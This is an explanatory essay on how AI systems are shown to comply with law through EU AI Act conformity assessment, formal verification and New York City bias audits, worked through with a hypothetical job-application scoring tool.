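# Conformity Assessment, Formal Verification and Bias Audits as Evidence That an AI System Complies

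## What counts as showing that an AI system complies

AI laws now oblige some companies to show that a system meets stated requirements before they sell or use it. The three main ways to show this are conformity assessment, formal verification and audits. In a conformity assessment, someone checks the system, its documents and the process behind it against a law or technical standard. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a precisely stated property. A bias audit measures how a system's results differ between groups of people, and a compliance audit examines whether an organisation follows the rules that bind it or its own published commitments.

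Conformity assessment, formal verification and bias audits all began outside AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, grew out of the certification of manufactured goods. Engineers were proving properties of conventional software and hardware before researchers adapted the methods to neural networks, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) recount in *When to Trust AI*. The calculations in New York City's bias audit follow US federal guidelines on employee selection, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). More recently, all three have been applied to systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

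### A tool that scores job applications

Suppose a software company develops a neural network that scores job applications and sells it under its own name. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the company is the provider. An employer with staff in New York City and in the EU uses the network in its own hiring, which makes it the deployer. The network is a very long formula. It turns each application into a list of numbers (years of experience, length of career gaps, an aptitude-test result, features of the text) and combines them into a score between 0 and 100, using weights that a training program fitted to the records of past applicants. Recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants first. They can overrule the score, but it counts for more than anything else in the file.

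That last detail brings the tool under New York's Local Law 144 of 2021, which forbids employers to use such tools without a recent bias audit. Under the rule of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights the output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. The EU's AI Act uses a different test. Its *Annex III* classifies systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk, and the Act requires a conformity assessment before such systems are marketed. The European Commission's *Employment* includes the example of a ranking tool much like this one, which is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. An employer with an American head office would probably still be covered.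 The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, advises that a US company using a recruitment tool on candidates based in the EU may be directly subject to the Act.

### Requirement, specification, evidence, attestation

To say that the tool "complies" is to run four things together.

ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a stated need or expectation. It can be detailed or general, and it can appear in a law, a standard or a technical document. Legal requirements for AI tend to be general. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) read Articles 10 and 27 of the Act as requiring people to design, train and deploy systems in a way that prevents discriminatory outcomes. Nobody can check a hiring tool against that requirement until someone specifies how to measure discrimination, which groups to compare and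 which applicants to include.

A specification answers those questions by stating exactly what the system must do, so that someone can check the system against it. For the hiring tool, it might require that, among last year's applicants, the share of women scoring above the interview cut-off be at least 90% of the share of men. An assessor can compute both shares, but somebody had to choose the 90% figure and decide to compare pass rates rather than, say, the later job performance of the people who passed. A court can therefore find that a tool breaks the requirement even though it meets the specification.

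Evidence is anything that bears on whether the system meets the specification, such as test results, measurements, proofs, and records of who approved what and when. Once someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that it suffices, the last step is attestation, in which a person or body issues a statement that the system fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC warn that the assurance in such a statement is not by itself a legal guarantee, and their vocabulary does not define "compliance". Regulators and courts ultimately decide whether a system complies with a law, and they may consider an attestation among other things.

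Turning a legal requirement into a specification takes a great deal of judgement, and for AI this work is unfinished. Buscemi and colleagues attempted it by sorting the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems under eleven headings, breaking each heading into smaller requirements, and giving each requirement one or more methods of checking. One method under fairness is to verify that somebody has applied fairness metrics across protected groups. It sets no value that the metrics must reach, so a hiring tool with a large gap between men and women could pass this check as long as somebody had measured the gap. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their breakdown as a definitive reading of the law, and they expect it to differ in other sectors. European technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail, but they are late. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament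 and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lawmakers partly blamed the delay for a heavier compliance burden than they had expected.

The same mapping gives a rough idea of what kind of evidence the Act calls for. Buscemi and colleagues list 66 methods, of which 53 are controls (checks on governance, documentation and procedure) and 13 are tests of how the system behaves. Another team would no doubt count differently, but the proportion fits a law with whole articles on quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

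### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and note that it can also show that they are not. The AI Act's wording allows for both outcomes. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating "whether" a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Neither definition specifies who should do the demonstrating, for which ISO/IEC use three terms.

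A first-party assessment is one that the provider of the object carries out itself. An assessment by a hired consultant is also first-party if the provider controls the consultant's work. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as an employer who tries out the hiring tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also put regulators who implement consumer-protection law in this group, as representatives of users. A third-party assessment comes from a person or body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

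The attestations have different names as well. A first-party attestation is a declaration and a third-party one is a certification, while second-party attestation has no name of its own. (ISO, whose initials appear on many certificates, issues none of them. As ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains, companies have to go to an outside certification body.)

Under the "neutrality principle" in guidance from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), authors should write requirements so that a supplier, a purchaser or an independent body could each assess conformity with them. How well this works depends on how exact the requirement is. Two honest assessors checking the same network against the same mathematical property should reach compatible answers, but they may well disagree about whether a company's risk management is adequate. When such disagreement is possible, it matters who pays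 the assessors and who can dismiss them.

### Three forms of claim

A conformity assessment mostly shows that the provider followed the required process and documented it. Under internal control, the procedure set out in Annex VI of the EU AI Act, the provider of the hiring tool would have to confirm that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products, meets the Act's terms. It would also have to check its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and verify that the way it developed the tool and plans to monitor it matches that documentation. The assessment can cover human oversight, record-keeping and data handling, none of which anyone could capture in a formula. It can also cover the tool's behaviour, because the documentation should contain test results. But the provider chooses which tests to run, and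 a company can follow a sound process and still produce a poor hiring tool.

Formal verification yields a narrower and much stronger claim: "the property holds for every input in this set". ("Verification" alone is a looser word. ISO/IEC use it for confirming any claim by objective evidence.) Kwiatkowska and Zhang state the problem as a pair of conditions. Write f for the network, P for a condition on inputs and Q for a condition on outputs. The task is to establish that

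for every input x, if x satisfies P, then f(x) satisfies Q.

For the hiring tool, the provider would have to write down such a pair and prove it. Suppose one applicant scores 74 and the interview cut-off is 70. Let P describe every application identical to hers except that the career gap may be any length up to 24 months and the aptitude-test result may differ by up to two points. Let Q be "the score is at least 70". A proof covers every combination, whereas a tester could try a million and miss the one that fails. The verifier can prove that the property holds, find a counterexample (here, a particular gap and test result that would put her below the cut-off), or return an inconclusive result.

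The proof covers only the network as the verifier encodes it, not the software that extracts dates from a CV or the recruiter who reads the list. It also does not show that 74 was a fair score to begin with. Neither Annex VI nor the New York rule requires such a proof, so a provider would be supplying it by choice. Doing so would also go beyond the advice of Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who recommend these methods for safety-critical and security-critical settings because they take a lot of computation.

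A bias audit reports what the rates were in a past sample. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the example of a CV-screening tool that put forward 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). For a tool that gives scores, an independent auditor would have to calculate what share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two scored above the median, and compare each share with that of the highest-scoring group. The employer would then have to publish a summary before using the tool. The duty falls on the employer, though the provider may arrange the audit, whereas under internal control in the EU the duty falls on the provider. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the provider, so the audit is a third-party activity in ISO/IEC's terms.

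New York's bias audit is less clearly an audit as ISO/IEC define the term. They define an audit as finding out how far an object fulfils requirements fixed beforehand, and New York fixed no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action, whatever the results. An employer can therefore satisfy Local Law 144 with a tool that produces very unequal rates, although separate laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor's work is closer to what ISO/IEC call testing, the determination of a characteristic by a set procedure. The resulting measurement is evidence about the tool, but it supports an attestation only that somebody took the measurement.

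### What learning systems change

A reviewer can find the line of code that makes an ordinary program reject applicants without a driving licence, but the hiring network has no such line. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe neural networks as "fully data-driven", unlike the models of conventional software for which verification was developed. New York City's rule similarly distinguishes machine learning and related techniques by whether a computer, at least in part, identifies the inputs and how much importance to give them.

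The documentation for a conformity assessment can record the training data, the architecture, the test scores and the name of everyone who signed off, yet still not contain the rule the tool uses to rank people, because nobody wrote that rule.

Formal verification runs into difficulty earlier, when someone has to write the specification. Companies train a network to pick promising applicants largely because they cannot state exactly what makes an applicant promising, and a property must be stated before it can be proved. Proofs about learning systems therefore tend to cover side conditions, above all that small changes to an input do not change the answer. These conditions are still worth proving. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial,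 but it shows that a correct answer on one input does not guarantee correct answers on nearly identical inputs, which weakens the case for trusting a test set.

The pass rates in a bias audit depend on both the network and the applicants. The same network will produce different rates at a hospital and a bank because different people apply. New York allows an employer that has never used a tool to rely on an audit of other employers' data, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that those employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. A first-time user could therefore hold a valid audit based on data from people unlike any of its own applicants.

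Suppose the provider retrains the hiring network every month on new records. Each retraining changes the weights, which can change every score. Last month's proof and last month's rates then describe a network that is no longer in use, although the New York audit stays valid for a year from its date. The EU definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and Buscemi and colleagues take the Act to require continuous monitoring in addition to any certification at a single point in time. ISO/IEC use the term "surveillance" for repeating an assessment so that the statement based on it stays valid. Occasional surveillance may be enough for a product with a fixed design. The provider of the hiring tool has to decide whether to repeat the work every month or keep showing customers a statement about a network it has already replaced.

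## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, step by step

The provider of the hiring tool must complete a conformity assessment before the first sale, but most of the work comes earlier. Before the assessment can begin, the provider has to establish that the tool is high-risk, build it to the Act's requirements, set up a quality management system and write the technical documentation.

### From classification to documentation

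An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The EU laws listed in Annex I already require third-party assessment for some products, including some lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight points, from biometrics (point 1) to justice and democratic processes (point 8). Recruitment falls under point 4, largely regardless of the underlying technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies point 4 to an AI agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails.

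Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. The hiring tool evaluates how well each applicant is likely to perform at work, which is profiling under EU data protection law, so its provider could not use the exemption. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system. National authorities should be able to ask for that document, according to the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

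Articles 9 to 15 then set seven requirements for the system:

- Article 9: a risk management system that runs for the system's whole life and covers health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10: training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, with checks for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation, ready before sale and kept up to date.
- Article 12: automatic logs of events while the system runs.
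- Article 13: instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly.
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it.
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these requirements into questions for the provider, such as whether it has a risk management system and whether it used high-quality datasets. Anyone with access to the files can answer the first question, but answering the second requires a threshold, which the Act does not set. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, so the provider itself would choose a figure like the hiring tool's 90%.

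Article 17 sets requirements for the company rather than the tool. The company must have a quality management system with thirteen elements, including design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting, procedures for handling modifications, and a statement of the responsibilities of managers and staff. Under the July 2026 amendment, companies must scale their quality management system to their size, and small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may meet some of the elements in a simplified way, but the level of protection must stay the same.

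Both assessment routes depend heavily on the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. For the hiring tool, the provider would describe:

- the intended purpose, what the network optimises, and the assumptions behind that choice;
- where the records of past applicants came from, and how staff labelled and cleaned them;
- the metrics used in testing, including any for potentially discriminatory effects, with signed and dated test reports;
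- the accuracy to expect for particular groups of people;
- the plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

Article 11 requires the documentation to show that the system complies as well as describe it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies have to accept.

### Which procedure Article 43 prescribes

The procedure depends on the system's category, and the Act's own rules give the provider a choice only for biometric systems.

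A provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body (an outside organisation that a state has designated to do such assessments) only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that support an EU law, and common specifications are rules that the Commission adopts when standards are missing. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a notified body in four cases: neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available; the provider applied a standard only in part or not at all; common specifications exist but the provider did not apply them; or a standard carries a restriction, in which case the notified body is required only for the restricted part.

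For now, the condition for internal control is hard to meet. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. Unless further standards or common specifications appear in time, a company that sells remote face recognition will need a notified body. The company may choose any notified body, but if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority takes that role.

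For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider always uses internal control, whether or not it has applied any standard. A notified body therefore does not assess the hiring tool, nor a credit-scoring model, an exam-marking system or software that helps officials examine asylum applications. A press release on PresseBox for a voluntary AI certificate states that manufacturers must have a notified body verify the conformity of AI products in higher risk classes, which is true of some high-risk systems but wrong for most of the uses in Annex III.

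Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with additions from the AI Act that lawmakers rewrote in 2026.

### The two routes compared

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies it once | The body assesses it, then audits it periodically |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it | The body examines it and can demand more evidence |
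| Tests | The provider's own | The provider's own, extra tests on demand, and the body's own tests if it is not satisfied |
| Training, validation and test data | No outside access | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| The trained model | No outside access | Access as a last resort |
| Outcome | The provider's declaration | A certificate or a reasoned refusal; with a certificate, the provider's declaration |
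| Later changes | The provider judges whether to reassess | The body judges whether to reassess |

Annex VI of the AI Act contains only the three checks outlined earlier. It prescribes no method or minimum sample, and it does not require the staff who assess the system to be separate from those who built it. A European standard on the framework for these assessments was still under development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025).

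Annex VII is much more detailed. Suppose a company wants to sell a system that identifies faces in a crowd. It applies to a notified body for assessments of its quality management system and of the AI system's technical documentation. In each application, it must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which prevents it from trying several at once and choosing the most lenient.

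Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body starts with the documents. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It may require the company to supply further evidence or run further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's tests do not satisfy it. It gets access to the model, including its parameters, only if it needs this to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means of doing so, and gives reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

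Under this order, a notified body could not attempt formal verification of a neural network until every other method had failed, because a proof requires the network's weights. It could, however, ask the provider for a proof as further evidence.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it fails, the body refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the company must retrain the system before reapplying. After approval, the company must report intended changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. The body also visits the premises, audits the quality management system periodically and may test the system again. The hiring tool's provider must also monitor its product after sale, but no outside body visits to check that it does.

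### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The biggest change to the routes concerns regulated products. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) mapped which procedures each sector's law allows. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name. They found that many sector procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. In one common combination, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then declares that its production matches the specimen. That may suit a physical product that stays the same, but when the product has an AI component, it does not assess how the company handles changing or unexpected behaviour.

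The original Article 43(3) gave notified bodies in these sectors the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models, but did not require them to assess the quality management system. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added that assessment and removed the powers. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some AI products could then pass after organisational checks alone. The version that the Parliament and the Council adopted improves on both texts by keeping the powers and adding both the quality management assessment and the periodic audits. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 still shows the old paragraph, with a notice that it is out of date.

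If a sector's law lets a manufacturer assess its own product after applying harmonised standards, the new paragraph preserves that option when the product has an AI safety component. However, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. A system that falls under both a listed product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure. This arrangement no longer covers machinery. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

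Most custom-made medical devices need no notified body, even when medical-device law puts them in a high-risk class. The AI Act's product category covers only products that must undergo third-party assessment, so AI safety components in those devices are not "high-risk" under the Act, and Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to them. Jacobs and colleagues call this gap urgent, and the amendments to Article 6 do not address it.

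Notified bodies that already work under the listed product laws may assess AI systems in their sectors if an authority has checked their independence and competence against certain AI Act criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment's recitals describe their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article only sets a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body with a pending application can keep assessing after the deadline.

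The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. When such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies that act on its behalf, and the provider pays for it. Most of these assessments will probably involve biometric systems, since regulated products are largely outside the arrangement. A hiring tool built on its provider's own general-purpose model could come under the AI Office's supervision, but it would still go through internal control.

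Lawmakers also postponed the requirements, which were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale. A company that lawfully launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not change the design significantly. The rules on modifications determine whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change.

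### From the declaration to market surveillance

Once the assessment is complete, the provider of the hiring tool signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 and keeps it available to authorities for ten years. The provider then applies the CE marking, which companies use to indicate that a product meets EU requirements. For software, the marking can be digital. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking. A hiring tool's marking has no number because its assessment doesn't involve a notified body.

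Before the sale, the provider also registers itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The entry includes the intended purpose, a basic description of the data and operating logic, and a copy of the declaration. An applicant or journalist could learn from the entry that the tool exists and that its provider has declared it compliant. The technical documentation, including the test results, stays with the company.

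Outside scrutiny comes later, if at all. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on the market, can obtain the documentation and datasets, but can obtain source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. A regulator may therefore be the first outsider to look at the hiring tool's training data, perhaps years after employers began using the tool. Authorities can order corrections, restrict a system or have it withdrawn. A provider that breaches its main obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

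The provider must collect data on how the tool performs in use and report serious incidents to these authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination against applicants could qualify, but the provider can report it only if someone notices it.

### Should providers assess themselves?

Recital 125 of the Act justifies internal control largely on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk. An engineer who knows how lifts fail, for example, may know little about discrimination in recruitment. The recital describes the limit on outside assessment as appropriate "at least in an initial phase". A provider also has to pay its notified body for the first assessment, later audits and the review of changes, which could add up quickly for a company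 that retrains its system every month.

The most pressing reason is the scarcity of reviewers. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. Team-NB's members sell these reviews, so they had little commercial reason to understate their capacity, although they may have wanted faster designation. Delays would be worse if the same organisations also had to review hiring, credit and education tools.

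Even the present number of designated bodies is hard to establish. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. The clearest public milestone so far is an accreditation, which falls short of designation. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometric AI systems, the first accreditation of its kind under the Act. DEKRA described itself as authorised to conduct conformity assessments, but accreditation only attests that a body is competent. *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the state must still designate the body and notify the Commission and the other member states, and that only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments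 under the Act. DEKRA's announcement is therefore evidence that it is a serious candidate, but not that any state had designated a body by then.

Each designation covers only certain types of system, so even a total would not settle the matter. The amendment's new list of designation codes has three for biometric systems and none specifically for recruitment.

Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company that wrote the documentation, chose the tests and set the thresholds also decides whether the result is good enough, and it loses sales if the answer is no. Jacobs and colleagues also argue that a single inspection is inconclusive when a system keeps learning or nobody can follow its workings. In their view, an assessor must also examine how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour, and return to check whether it follows its own procedures. Annex VII largely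 meets both conditions, while Annex VI covers the organisation but requires only one examination of it. An accreditation body has an institutional interest in third-party assessment, but the text of the two annexes does contain the difference they point to.

Outside assessment also has a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body. Scholars cited by Jacobs and colleagues have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies with such contracts. A notified body would have to interpret the same vague terms as the provider, such as "appropriate" accuracy. The more dependable gains from Annex VII are probably practical, because someone other than the provider can open the datasets, run tests that the provider did not choose, and return after approval.

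Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move systems under points 2 to 8 to the notified-body procedure "or parts thereof" by delegated act, without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within three months, which they can extend by another three. Applying only parts of the procedure looks promising, since the Commission could require periodic outside audits of hiring-tool providers while leaving the assessment before sale to the providers themselves. That would address the complaint about one-off checks and put less strain on notified bodies than full assessment.

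The EU is unlikely to require third-party assessment of hiring tools soon. The requirements for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how internal control performs under the Act. Authorities would also have to designate assessment bodies with expertise in recruitment, and no provider of a hiring tool needs such a body under the current rules.

### What a declaration of conformity establishes

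By signing the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15. The declaration identifies the system, cites any standards applied, and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. If the hiring tool turns out to breach the Act, the provider is still responsible, even if a consultant helped with the assessment. Together with the CE marking, the declaration also allows the provider to offer the tool throughout the EU without separate approval in each country.

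As with any attestation, an authority can still find that the tool does not comply. Under Article 82, it can require measures even for a compliant system that presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A certificate from a notified body would strengthen the evidence but would not remove that power. The voluntary certificates that testing companies sell have even less legal effect. The one announced on PresseBox, for example, does not replace the declaration or entitle a manufacturer to use the CE marking.

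Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that CE marking does not protect them from product liability, and that passing an assessment will often not show that a system meets all mandatory safety requirements. If a rejected applicant sued the employer for discrimination, the employer could submit the provider's declaration of conformity as evidence, but it would not settle the case.

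## Technical standards and the presumption of conformity

Lawmakers deliberately left terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data undefined in the AI Act. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do may avoid having to argue about what the law means.

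A standard might make "sufficiently representative" checkable by requiring the provider of the hiring tool to list the groups of applicants it expects, record each group's share of the training data, compare that with the group's share of people applying for such jobs, and explain any difference above five percentage points. This clause is invented, but a standard can contain one like it. An assessor could check every step against the files.

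The European Commission reviews finished standards against a checklist agreed with the standards bodies. It described the checklist in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

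If a standard passes this review, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and the European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies confirms that it also applies to parts of a standard. An authority can rebut the presumption, but it has to show what is wrong. A standard has no such effect until its reference is published. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

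Under internal control, the presumption for the hiring tool would rest on the provider's own judgement that it had met the standard.

### The timetable

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the Act, and replaced that request with an amended version in 2025. According to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter, the standards were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026.

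In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. That October the standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee, reported in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that a draft that did well in the public enquiry, when anyone can comment, could also be published without a final formal vote.

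The first result was EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

EN 18286 was still the only such standard that month. The remaining standards, which cover subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, have a target date of the end of December 2026. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after publication. At that pace, standards that met the target would take effect in spring 2027, before the requirements for hiring tools apply in December 2027. But the Commission's complaint about detail probably matters more for a standard on accuracy or data than for one on company procedures,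 so the later reviews could well take longer.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it did not plan to write common specifications instead of relying on the standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance might help a provider interpret the Act, but it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

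### How little the first presumption covers

EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1), on the elements of the quality management system, and with the first sentence of Article 11(1), on having technical documentation ready and up to date. The presumption does not cover the next part of Article 11(1), which requires that documentation to show that the system complies. Nor does it cover the articles on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

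The presumption of conformity covers only the quality management system, which is easy to miss because the standard also deals with related subjects. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, and describes the standard as translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". For instance, a quality management system needs procedures for handling data. If the provider of the hiring tool has such procedures and follows them, the law presumes that its quality management system complies, but not that the records of past applicants were of good quality.

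Sellers of the standard have been less careful. In July, BSI, the UK's national standards body, advertised its edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). There was no presumption at the time, because the Official Journal had not yet published the standard's reference, and the one that came in October is far narrower than BSI's phrase suggests.

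EN 18286 also departs from the Commission's own checklist, which prefers requirements on products to requirements on companies. This is hard to avoid in a standard for Article 17, which regulates the company. Still, the first standard cited for the Act gives an assessor nothing to measure on the AI system itself.

### Process standards and pass marks

A process standard sets out the steps a provider must follow. For a hiring tool, it might require the provider to choose an accuracy metric, justify the choice, test the tool before each release and have a named manager sign the results. Other standards set a pass mark for the product itself, such as an error rate below 5% on a specified test. An assessor can check conformity with either kind, but only a pass mark on a well-chosen test would distinguish a good hiring tool from a poor one whose provider had followed the same process.

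Neither kind of standard currently covers the Act's rule on accuracy. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, but it does not name a metric or set a minimum level. The provider chooses the metric, the minimum level and the test data, and each choice can change the result.

Suppose the provider tests the hiring tool on 1,000 past applications. Recruiters had judged 100 of the applicants suitable. The tool scores 200 people above the interview cut-off, including 70 of the suitable 100. It therefore gets 840 applications right: the 70 suitable people above the cut-off and 770 of the 900 unsuitable people, who scored below it.

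| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy: share of all applications classified correctly | 840 / 1,000 | 84% |
| Recall: share of suitable applicants who pass the cut-off | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Precision: share of those passing who are suitable | 70 / 200 | 35% |

The provider could truthfully declare any of these figures. The highest is the least informative, because a program that rejected everybody would still classify 900 of the 1,000 applications (90%) correctly. A rejected applicant would care most about recall, while an employer with little time for interviews might prefer precision.

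The choice of test data matters just as much. Suppose the 100 suitable applicants were 60 men and 40 women, and the tool passed 45 of the men (75%) and 25 of the women (62.5%). On another set of records, with 90 suitable men and 10 suitable women, the same tool would be expected to pass about 74 of the 100, raising its recall from 70% to 74%. The labels are also a problem, because "suitable" here means that a recruiter thought so, and a tool that copies the recruiters' prejudices will do well on the test. The provider could use later job performance instead, but it has no such record for applicants whom employers turned down.

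Whether the tool passes also depends on the recall threshold the provider sets. With a threshold of 72%, it would fail on the first set of records and pass on the second, while with 65% it would pass on both.

The Act does limit these choices. Since the provider must fix its metrics and thresholds in advance, it cannot lawfully lower a threshold after seeing the result. Under Article 10, an authority could object to test data in which nearly all the suitable applicants are men if the tool will be used on a more even mix. The accuracy figures for particular groups in the documentation would also show the gap between 75% and 62.5%. These limits do not settle whether 70% is good enough or whether that gap is acceptable.

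### Could a standard set the number?

The standards now in preparation may not set an accuracy threshold, and with good reason. They are mostly horizontal, meaning that they apply across sectors. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that EN 18286 is not specific to any sector. A single threshold would have to serve hiring tools, exam-marking software and safety components in lifts. An accuracy of 95% may be out of reach for predicting who will do well in a job, where experienced managers disagree with one another. For a component that decides whether lift doors are clear, one mistake in twenty would be far too many. A threshold low enough for hiring tools would therefore be useless for lift components.

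In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) count random variation in behaviour and dependence on data among the features that make AI unusually hard to standardise. The two sets of records above illustrate the dependence on data. A threshold means little unless the standard also specifies the data on which the provider must meet it.

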